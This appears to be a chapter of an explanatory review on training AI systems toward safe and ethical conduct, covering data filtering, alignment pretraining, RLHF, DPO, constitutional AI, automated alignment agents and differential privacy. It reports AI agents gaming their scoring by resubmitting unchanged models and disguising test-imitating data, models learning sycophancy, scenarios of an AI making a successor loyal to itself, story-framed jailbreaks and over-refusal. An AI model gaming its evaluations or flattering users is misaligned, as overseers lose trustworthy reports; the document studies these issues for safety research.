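Deleting a text also removes any useful information in it. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota is disturbing, but excluding all material on lynching would leave a gap in a model's knowledge of history. Maini and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite such pages. In their example, the rewritten page is a conversation in which a child asks about the postcard and a parent explains the racism behind it.

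The experiment used models with 1.7 billion parameters and a collection of mostly educational web pages. Classifiers gave each text a harmfulness score from 0 to 5. The team rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3 and turned those that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They also used these dialogues to make articles that teach the moral point without the conversation.

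All the models then received the same kind of safety post-training, after which they refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared only after the team trained them further on school mathematics, which is harmless but can make models less likely to refuse. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with after this further training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
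|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With warning labels as well | about 8% |

The warning label is a special token that the team scattered through harmful passages and never put in harmless ones. The model learns to predict the label near harmful text. While the model writes an answer, software can check how likely the label is to come next and drop the continuations where the label is most likely. Adding the labels only in post-training worked much worse, and the model answered about 30 per cent of harmful requests.

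Training on the safest texts alone made the model worse. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen harmful patterns. The difference is five points at one model size, so it is better evidence that deletion failed to help than that deletion does harm. They also credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. Because they added the materials in a fixed order, their results don't show how well moral education would have worked alone.

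The paper is also inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its test on 300 harmless requests that looked harmful found none.

### Changing how the data portray AI

Web text contains novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. A model that later has to answer as "an AI assistant" might draw on them to predict how an AI behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

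One model was trained on unfiltered text. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. For one of these models, the added documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations. For the other, they showed AI systems considering the same bad options and rejecting them.

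The test presented thousands of scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's specification or to the AI's own goals. Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. The model trained with added bad examples chose it 51 per cent of the time, and the one trained with good examples 9 per cent.

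Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so neither 45 nor 51 per cent shows much of a preference. The evidence that stories about evil machines corrupt a model is therefore weak. On a separate set of questions, for which the team had written no matching documents, the bad examples made no difference. The good examples still lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

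The benefit persisted after post-training. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good examples. Oddly, the model with bad examples also ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target.

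The method is fairly practical because adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout, so a developer could apply it to an existing model. However, it lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

However, choosing between two written options is very different from acting well. The team also had the resources to train each version only once. The method would teach a bad specification as readily as a good one. In the successor scenario, the "right" answer is to follow whatever the developer's document says.

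### Why facts are easier to remove than values

Filtering training data works better for keeping private facts out of a model than for preventing cruelty. If a neighbour's diagnosis appears only in three forum posts, a model trained without them cannot learn it. But a model can compose an insult from ordinary words, and it can comply with a stalker's request without having seen one like it. Deleting cruel text also removes examples of what the model should recognise and decline.

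O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, from propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They tested this distinction on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to retraining than the other, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that both models were small and that large ones may not behave the same way.

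Tice and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation, because removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices. But a model trained with both the filtering and good examples did about as well as one trained with good examples alone.

Rathi and Radford's finding looks like a more serious exception. Their models with little medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, probably because refusing a whole subject takes only enough knowledge to recognise it. An assistant that has to help a nurse with a patient's file and turn away a stalker cannot decide by subject, because both requests are medical. It has to know something about why people keep an illness private and how others misuse the information.

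### What filters throw away

Filters remove some useful text. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible LLMs*, report an earlier finding that removing toxic text made models produce less of it but lowered their performance on some other tasks. They add that cleaning a very large collection may be too expensive and that fine-tuning can be a workable alternative. The small computing bill for filtering in *Deep Ignorance* weakens the objection about cost. Testing how a filter affects a model is still expensive, because it requires training one from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000.

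Filtering also removes text about some groups disproportionately. Stranisci and colleagues ran four widely used filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One was a list of sexual words that developers have used to clean well-known training collections. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the list flagged 77 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 per cent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 99 per cent of those mentioning Central Americans, while a classifier for toxic language flagged only 8 per cent of the same sentences. This gap suggests that the list matched particular words rather than harmful content.

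These percentages don't show how often the filters delete an ordinary sentence about transgender people, because the comparison left out sentences that no filter had flagged. The bias also depends on the filter. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than other mentions, because it contains few words about them.

Earlier studies that Stranisci and colleagues review help explain the pattern. Classifiers for hate speech reproduce the stereotypes of the people who labelled their training examples. They mistake slurs that queer speakers use among themselves for abuse, and they perform worst on texts by the communities they are supposed to protect. Filters based on word lists have also removed writing by sex educators. A model trained on less text by these groups and more text about them by others may describe them worse, though Stranisci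 and colleagues did not train models to measure this.

The two students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that the filters flagged. This probably overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. But it is high enough to question the assumption that deletion is the cautious choice.

The same filters let through much that a developer might want to remove. Stranisci and colleagues ran a Meta safety classifier on about 257,000 sentences that had passed all four filters, and a third of its warnings concerned privacy. None of the four filters screens for private information, which requires separate tools.

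Hiding single tokens would keep some of the harmless text around a flagged word, but it would not remove the bias. A classifier that treats "transgender" as a sign of pornography would still hide that word. Developers can reduce the problem by measuring error rates separately for different groups and dialects before they delete anything, and by having members of those groups read part of the sample.

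### What developers disclose

Developers decide for themselves what to remove from their training data, apart from material the law forbids them to use. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several large developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but that none had said precisely what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

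The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is not much more informative. It covers pretraining filters in one paragraph. The developer removed sexual content, sensitive personal details and duplicate texts, which a model is more likely to memorise, and plans to add detection of "individual harms". The paragraph gives no error rates or figure for the amount removed, and mentions no check for bias.

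Developers have some justification for keeping the details of their filtering secret. A list of everything a developer considered too dangerous to train on would help people find that material, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out for a similar reason. But they published their code, their models, the share of documents removed and the error rates of their keyword list, so a company could publish such figures without releasing the dangerous text.

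Maini and colleagues propose that every published data set come with a "data safety report card" showing how the harmfulness scores are distributed and how often phrases from each category of harmful content occur per million tokens. Outsiders could use the card to see what remains in a data set, but to detect the bias that Stranisci and colleagues describe, they would also need to know what the developer removed and who wrote it.

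## Training the model towards ethical conduct

Developers train most of the behavior described in a specification into the model only in post-training, after pretraining on the filtered data. They usually combine several methods, which differ mainly in the data required and in who decides which answer is better.

The vocabulary of model training is imprecise. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 techniques for adapting an existing model, and notes that "fine-tuning" can mean adjusting all of a model's parameters, adjusting only some of them, or training a small added component. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties for some fine-tuning but does not give the term a technical definition.

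### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest method is to show the model requests together with answers worth imitating. People whom the developer hires often write both. As in pretraining, the model predicts each next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the written answer more probable. For a request x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

−[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

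where π is the probability that the model gives to a token. If the written answer begins with "I" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.2, the word adds 1.6 to the total. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts this to 0.1.

When a model is trained on example responses, the people who write them judge what counts as ethical conduct. This method suits conduct that people can demonstrate, such as declining politely and offering something useful instead, and it can work with fairly little data. In PALMS, an early method from OpenAI, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a curated set of questions and answers about social and ethical matters, checked its output, and added examples where it still fell short.

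A model can't learn from one good answer which other answers are bad, or why. If every example that mentions an illness ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever an illness is mentioned. Writers of training examples can reduce this over-refusal by including pairs of similar requests that need different answers, such as a nurse's question about a patient and a stalker's question about the same patient.

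Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to ethics, because the same parameters serve many purposes. Developers therefore often train on the examples only once or a few times. Another precaution is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains an adapter, two thin tables of numbers whose product is added to a large table of the original parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves computing power and lets the developer remove the adapter later, but training so few numbers can still change the model's conduct a lot.

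### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2024) describes RLHF in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning. In the second, the tuned model writes pairs of answers to the same requests, people mark the one they prefer in each pair, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. In the third, the reward model scores new answers, and the developer trains the tuned model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

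The reward model turns a request and an answer into a single number, r. The usual formula for comparing answers a and b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If one answer leads by 1, the formula predicts that people will choose it 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 3 raises this to 95 per cent. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score does not change it. A reward of 7 therefore means only that raters would probably prefer the answer to one with a reward of 6, not that the answer is ethical.

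The formula also hides disagreement among raters. Suppose that 73 of 100 raters firmly prefer one answer and 27 firmly prefer the other. The reward model learns a gap of about 1 between the two answers' scores, the same gap it would learn if all 100 raters were unsure and leaned slightly towards the first answer.

In RLHF, the judgement comes from the raters and from whoever wrote their instructions. The method suits qualities that are hard to define but easy to recognise, such as tact. Training the reward model takes many comparisons, but the model can then score far more answers than people could read.

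A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A detailed answer may help a stalker, for example, and raters who weigh everything together may reward the detail. Ji and colleagues describe a variant, Safe RLHF, which trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm under a limit. This is closer to how most people think about a neighbour's privacy, which should not be traded for a stalker's convenience. However, because the limit applies to average harm, a model can meet it and still make a serious disclosure on rare occasions.

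### How the training shifts the odds

A reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble those the raters saw. If training chased the score alone, the model could drift into strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each answer y to a request x, training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

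Here π₀ is the starting model's probability for the answer, π is the new model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ji and colleagues also give an optional term that keeps training the model on its original pretraining text, which helps it retain general ability.

The best possible result under this penalty has a simple form. Moving probability from one answer to another stops paying when the expression above has the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

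π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose a user asks for a neighbour's medical history, and the starting model names a diagnosis with probability 0.6 and declines with probability 0.4. Naming the diagnosis has a reward of 0, declining has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. Naming the diagnosis then has a weight of 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.6, and declining has a weight of 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of about 0.83 for declining and 0.17 for naming the diagnosis.

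So about one person in six still gets the diagnosis. This kind of training changes the probability of each answer but can't eliminate any that the starting model might give, since a positive probability times exp(r/β) is never zero. It also can't introduce an answer that the starting model would never give, because the probability stays at zero whatever the reward. This is one reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning.

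The formula also helps to explain why clever wording can get a trained model to comply. If the starting model would comply with a request for the diagnosis "as a short story" 99.9 per cent of the time, the same gap in reward raises the chance of a refusal from 0.1 per cent to only 0.7 per cent. Developers have to include such requests in the training, or the reward will be too weak to make the model refuse them reliably.

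A developer can lower β to make the bad answer even rarer, but this also amplifies the effect of every mistake in the reward. Suppose raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, and choose the flattering answer over an equally common honest one 55 times in 100. That corresponds to a lead of 0.2. The table shows the formula's results for both cases.

| β | Declines to name the diagnosis (starts at 40%, leads by 1) | Flatters the user (starts at 50%, leads by 0.2) |
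|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 88% |

With β at 1, the model flatters about as often as raters preferred flattery. Lowering β to 0.1 makes flattery the model's usual behavior, even though the raters' preference for it was too slight to notice in any one of them. Real training doesn't fully reach this theoretical result, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

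Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a likely product of human feedback, even if no rater wants it. Ji and colleagues offer one explanation. During training, doing what people want and winning their approval mostly lead to the same answers, so a system can learn to seek approval while appearing to do what people want. The two aims lead to different answers when a user is wrong and would like to hear otherwise. Comparisons in which the agreeable answer is plainly false are probably the most useful training data for reducing sycophancy.

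### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula makes it possible to skip the reward model. Rearranging it expresses the gap between two rewards through the model's own probabilities, and Z cancels out because it is the same for both answers. Putting that gap into the preference formula gives

P(a preferred to b) = σ( β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make this probability high for the choices that raters made. In the example above, the probability of declining rose from 0.4 to 0.83, and that of naming the diagnosis fell from 0.6 to 0.17. With β at 0.5, the expression in the brackets equals 1, which is the gap in reward that produced the shift.

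DPO needs the same kind of comparisons as RLHF, and the judgement comes from whoever made them. It is simpler to run because it doesn't require training a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning. It would be the natural choice for a small team with a fixed set of good comparisons. RLHF has an advantage when the model's answers change a lot during training, because the reward model can score the new answers, while a fixed set of comparisons covers only earlier ones.

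Another weakness of the formula is that it controls only the difference between two answers. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.30. If the preferred answer falls to 0.20 and the rejected one to 0.02, the predicted preference rises from 50 to 76 per cent, even though the model now gives the preferred answer less often. The lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. Developers therefore need to read what the tuned model writes as well as watch its training score.

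### Constitutional AI

Rating harmful answers is slow and can be unpleasant. Anthropic's constitutional AI gives much of this work to a model that follows written principles. The model first answers a difficult request, then criticises its draft against one of the principles and rewrites it. For example, if a draft revealed a neighbour's diagnosis and the principle protected private people's health information, the model would note the disclosure and remove it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers.

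In the second stage, a model chooses which answer in each pair better follows the principles, and its choices replace human ratings in training a reward model. The rest works like RLHF. Ji and colleagues report that AI feedback lowers the cost of training and that it did about as well as human feedback on summarising text.

This method uses requests and a list of principles as its data. The judgement comes partly from the people who write the principles and partly from the judging model's interpretation of them. The method makes most sense when a developer can state what it wants, needs many comparisons, or expects to change its mind, because rerunning a judge with a new principle takes less effort than instructing a new group of raters.

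Replacing many raters with one judging model changes the kind of mistakes that get into the reward. Different people make partly different mistakes, which can cancel out. A model that fails to recognise "back on the machine" as a medical detail may miss it every time, and training then amplifies the mistake. The principles can also cause over-refusal. If they describe only harms, the most cautious answer wins every comparison, including when a patient asks about her own results. To balance this, the principles need to include one that counts unhelpfulness as a fault.

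### Deliberative alignment

In constitutional AI, the model learns which answers the principles favour, but it may never learn to apply the principles when a user asks something new. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The method aims to teach the model the specification for its behaviour and how to reason from it.

The developer first gives the model a request together with the relevant rules, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A judging model, also given the rules, scores the result, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring attempts. Each training example contains the request, the reasoning and the answer, with the rules removed from the prompt so that the model has to learn to recall them. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as the reward.

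When a user claims to be a nurse and asks about a patient's dialysis, a model that has only learned from examples may treat the request like the most similar example it has seen. If the model can instead reason from the specification, it can work out that staff may need such information, that it can't check the claim in a public chat, and that a clinic's own system would have confirmed the user's identity. It could then explain dialysis in general and leave out the patient's details.

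The method needs a set of requests, a detailed specification and a model that can judge answers well, but no answers written by people. As in constitutional AI, the judgement comes from the people who write the specification and the model that scores answers against it. The method is the strongest candidate where small differences between requests change the right answer, and OpenAI has also used it to train models not to pursue their own goals covertly. It is less attractive for a small model that reasons poorly or a service that needs instant replies, because the reasoning takes time and computing power. People can check the reasoning for errors, although the written steps don't always show what determined the answer.

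### When the judge cannot tell

All these methods depend on someone or something recognising the better answer. Ji and colleagues say this becomes harder as systems improve, because frequent human checks are expensive and some work, such as a summary of a whole book or a long piece of code, is too complicated for a rater to assess. For example, an agent might write 4,000 lines of software for a clinic, one of which lets receptionists open psychiatric files. A rater who misses that line will reward the code.

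Several proposals aim to help the rater. A second model can point out flaws, so that the rater checks one line instead of 4,000. In recursive reward modelling, people use systems they have already trained to help them judge the next, more capable one. This assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it. In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a human judge, much as watching a game of Go to its end can show a beginner which side was ahead. Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Ji and colleagues note that it would work poorly for questions where the material is too large to show to the judge or too difficult for a person to understand.

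In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a more radical approach, the system treats its goal as uncertain and uses people's behaviour as evidence of what they want. Such a system would have less reason to manipulate its raters, because doing so would make that evidence less reliable. In principle, this solves the problem of placing too much confidence in a reward, but the methods used to train today's assistants still mostly optimise for a fixed score.

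### Tuning towards the Ten Commandments and the GDPR

*LLM for social good*, a 2026 study in the journal *Data & Policy*, tested whether fine-tuning can move a model towards a chosen set of values. The researchers used two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion, and two sets of values, one from the Ten Commandments and the other from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They reported that misalignment fell by roughly 25 to 70 per cent.

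In the experiment, a model wrote 100 principles for AI on each of six topics, such as security and privacy, then rewrote each principle to fit the chosen values. The researchers used the rewritten versions as target answers for supervised fine-tuning and gave more weight to topics where the rewriting had changed the text most. They repeated this for up to five rounds.

They measured misalignment with an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists u and v, the "value difference" is

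d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and can rise to 2 when they point in opposite ones. Before training, the researchers compared the original principles with the rewritten ones. Afterwards they compared the tuned model's principles with the rewritten ones, using examples that they had kept out of the training.

The reference point was therefore the model's own paraphrase of the Commandments or the law. Tuning brought the model's output closer to the kind of sentence it was trained on, as fine-tuning normally does. Style probably accounts for part of the change. In one example, "AI should be accountable and responsive to societal needs" gave way to a sentence beginning "You shall not manipulate public discourse", and starting any text with "You shall not" makes it look more like other commandments. The request also changed. The tuned model was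 asked to show ethical awareness, while the original principles were written without that instruction, so some of the improvement might have appeared without any training.

The results by topic give another reason for doubt. On security and privacy, Llama's distance fell by 70.5 per cent with the Ten Commandments and by 50.1 per cent with the GDPR. The Commandments contain nothing about personal data, and the researchers had to connect them to privacy through the bans on stealing, false witness and coveting. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they start from different distances. Even so, a measure of respect for privacy should probably not show a larger improvement with a text that never mentions privacy.

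The researchers acknowledge that the study's main limit is that their figures measure how a model expresses principles, not how it makes decisions. A model could write an excellent sentence about confidentiality and still give out the neighbour's diagnosis in the next conversation. They propose having experts rate the sentences as well. A better test would put requests like the stalker's to the model before and after the tuning, along with harmless medical questions to check for over-refusal. The study shows only that a few hundred examples can change how a small model talks about ethics.

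### Whose views remain

Post-training can also narrow the range of views in a model's answers, and the formula for the odds suggests how. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that reflects one view of family duty and 40 per cent prefer an answer that reflects another. If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to give either answer before post-training, afterwards it gives the majority's answer about 98 per cent of the time, so the raters' disagreement rarely shows in its answers.

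Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, had models play many different survey participants and checked how closely the spread of each model's answers matched that of real participants in the United States and China. Their most useful comparison is between Dolphin and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both built on Meta's Llama-3-8B. Dolphin's developers fine-tuned it on varied, automatically generated data, while Meta trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with supervised examples and human feedback.

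Dolphin matched the spread of human answers better and kept more of the difference between the two countries. The human-feedback model made fewer false statements and contradicted itself less often in the values it expressed. Liu and colleagues recommend combining the methods, with fine-tuning for range and human feedback for consistency. Their evidence fits the idea that human feedback narrows views but can't establish it, because the two models differ in their data as well as their training method. Liu and colleagues suspect that the varied data made the difference. Separating the causes would require training the same base model both ways on the same requests.

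They also found less demographic bias in base models, which have had no post-training, than in the tuned versions. The models best matched men and people over 30 in the American comparison, and women between 30 and 49 in the Chinese one. They matched people under 29 poorly in both.

Another of their results suggests that the narrowing can be reversed. On a scale where 1 means that predicted and real survey answers have the same spread, the base version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.765 and the Instruct version 0.613. The researchers then trained both directly on survey results, which raised the scores to 0.812 and 0.823. The Instruct version gained over four times as much, although Liu and colleagues conclude that such training helps base models more. When the researchers put the wrong country in the question, the retrained Instruct version still scored 0.786, so its gain came mostly from learning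 what survey answers look like in general rather than from learning about culture.

A wide range of views matters most when a user asks an assistant what people think, or when several answers are reasonable. When the assistant's conduct affects a third person, consistency is usually more important. For example, if 30 per cent of people think it is fine to read a partner's letters, a good survey simulator should reproduce that figure, but an assistant that helped users read the letters 30 per cent of the time would be a bad one.

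### Letting AI agents choose the method

There are so many methods and settings that finding a good combination takes researchers a lot of time. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes models with little human help, and reported fewer failures on flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's training). Chen, Wen and Kirchner then gave AI agents a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026).

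The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten kinds of failure, one at a time, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included flattery, deception, privacy violations and confident answers to questions the model could not answer. An agent read earlier research, wrote a training program, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received the model's scores on three to five tests. The agent could not train the model on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

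For each test, the score was the share of the remaining gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its overall score was zero, so an agent gained nothing by specialising in the easiest test.

For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also kept their gains on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost all simulated conversations that tested for bad conduct. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method for deception closed 85 per cent of the gap. The agents made less progress on flattery, closing only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap in two runs that served as baselines for testing parts of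 the set-up.

The agents' choices give some indication of when each method works. To reduce flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. To reduce power-seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, mostly direct preference optimisation (DPO). For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation when it scored better. They also edited the direction in the model's internal activity that controls refusal. Larger training sets did not improve the scores.

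About three quarters of the methods used text that the target model had written. This makes sense because the model could often already give the better answers, and training only had to make them more common. Training against a single test gave results that did not carry over to other tests. For example, a developer who tunes a model on one privacy test may get a model that does well only on that test.

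Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method did better on all seven failures that the researchers proposed ideas for. For deception, the best human idea closed 20 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison favours the agents and don't treat it as a direct contest. The agents could revise their work, and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky, while the researchers had one attempt and no feedback.

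The human ideas give better evidence of lost ability. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general ability. That check covered college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and a method failed only if the loss was statistically significant. The check could therefore miss small losses, as well as damage to other abilities, such as translation. Chen and colleagues also published the paper under a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and there they claim only to have "largely" preserved general ability.

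The researchers then tried the approach on a commercial model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already had some supervised training on relevant material. Claude Sonnet 5 produced the training data. This time the agent worked on all ten failures together, because correcting one can make another worse. The researchers rejected any method that increased over-refusal. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 per cent in simulated conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the model that Anthropic released. That version was trained on about 2,400 examples, while Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat.

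That is a striking saving, but the result may slightly overstate how well the agent's model performs, because the agent had spent those 60 hours improving its score on the same kind of simulated conversation. Anthropic's full training also has to cover much more than ten failures, so 2,400 examples would not replace it.

The agents sometimes exploited flaws in how they were scored, as a model can exploit an imperfect reward during training. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents disguised training data that imitated the tests. None of the flagged attempts was included in the reported results.

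Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry less about cheating on tests, which a monitor can look for, than about honest work with mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. Much alignment research involves questions without a clear test, and a convincing wrong answer could leave a developer sure that a dangerous model is safe. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established tests partly to avoid this problem. An agent has no score to improve for a failure that nobody has yet described, and they suggest training models to predict which new failures the next generation of models is likely to show.

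## Protecting personal data in training and use

The parameters of a model taught in post-training to withhold a person's diagnosis may still contain it. Privacy-preserving computation limits what anyone can learn about individuals when a developer uses their data for training or other computation.

### How personal data get out

During pretraining, a model sometimes fits a passage so closely that it can later reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. They test for it by giving the model the opening of a passage from the training data and checking whether it produces the rest. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to mean that the model's parameters encode enough features of the passage to generate it under certain conditions, without implying that the model holds a copy of the text. If the passage is someone's medical record, generating it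 still exposes their private information.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, cite earlier evidence that models repeat training data even when nobody is trying to extract it. They add that simple anonymisation doesn't protect people enough. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that masks personal data in text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*, it detects eight categories of detail, including names, addresses and account numbers. Illnesses are not among them. If the filter masked only the name in "Anna from number 12 is back on dialysis", people on her street would still recognise her.

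A model can also expose someone without repeating any of her data. If a dialysis clinic trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who can work out that the clinic used Anna's record learns that she is a patient there. Some data leak during use rather than training, because whatever a user types goes to the provider's computers.

The methods below hide different things from different people, so a developer often needs more than one.

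| Method | What it hides | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Whether training included a particular record | Anyone who can use or inspect the model |
| Federated learning | Raw data on a phone or in an organisation | The developer who trains the model |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each participant's data | The other participants |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data sent away for processing | Whoever runs the computer |
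| Trusted hardware | Data during processing | Whoever runs the computer, but not a dishonest chip maker |
| Machine unlearning | Data that have already shaped a model | Later users of the model |

A hospital could train a model entirely on encrypted records, for example, and the finished model could still recite them.

### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy places on each record's influence has an exact definition. The method relies on randomness, so the same data can lead to many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

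P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ is zero, including Anna's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. Researchers call ε the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The δ is a tiny allowance for results that break this limit.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the clinic used Anna's record, or odds of 1 to 1. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e², which is about 7.4. Odds of 7.4 to 1 are a probability of 7.4 / 8.4, or about 88 per cent. The table shows the highest probability the observer could reach under other privacy budgets, and repeats the calculation for an observer who began at 1 per cent.

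| ε | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 99.999% |

These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker will usually learn much less, so developers sometimes accept an ε of 8 or more. But at that level the formula guarantees very little, and the protection depends on known attacks being weak.

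The guarantee also covers only what a person's own record adds. If a model learns from other patients that a certain drug damages the kidneys, and Anna's colleagues know she takes it, they can guess at her illness whether or not the clinic used her record. When several records are about the same person, the basic rule is to multiply ε by the number of records. Three forum posts about Anna therefore raise ε from 2 to 6, and the limit from 88 per cent to 99.8 per cent.

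### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Developers usually apply differential privacy by changing how training updates a model's parameters. For each example, the training software computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every parameter to predict that example better. Ordinary training averages the gradients from a batch of examples and uses the average to update the parameters, while private training processes each gradient separately before averaging.

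The software picks the batch at random, giving each example a fixed chance of inclusion. It then clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that is longer than a set limit C. With C at 1, a gradient of length 5 from a very unusual post shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size B:

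g = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/|gᵢ|) + noise ]

The noise for every parameter follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. After the update, an accounting program calculates how much of the privacy budget training has used. Each update reveals a little more, so the program tracks the probabilities of different amounts of leakage. This gives a valid upper limit on the total that is lower than the sum of every update's worst case, which would soon be too high to be useful.

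Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, using a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 pieces of text. One piece could change the sum by at most C in any direction, compared with typical noise of 0.61C. If half the batch changed the sum in the same direction, as it might for a rule of grammar, the combined change could reach 259,000C, and the noise would hardly matter. Private training can therefore preserve patterns that many examples share while obscuring details that appear in only one.

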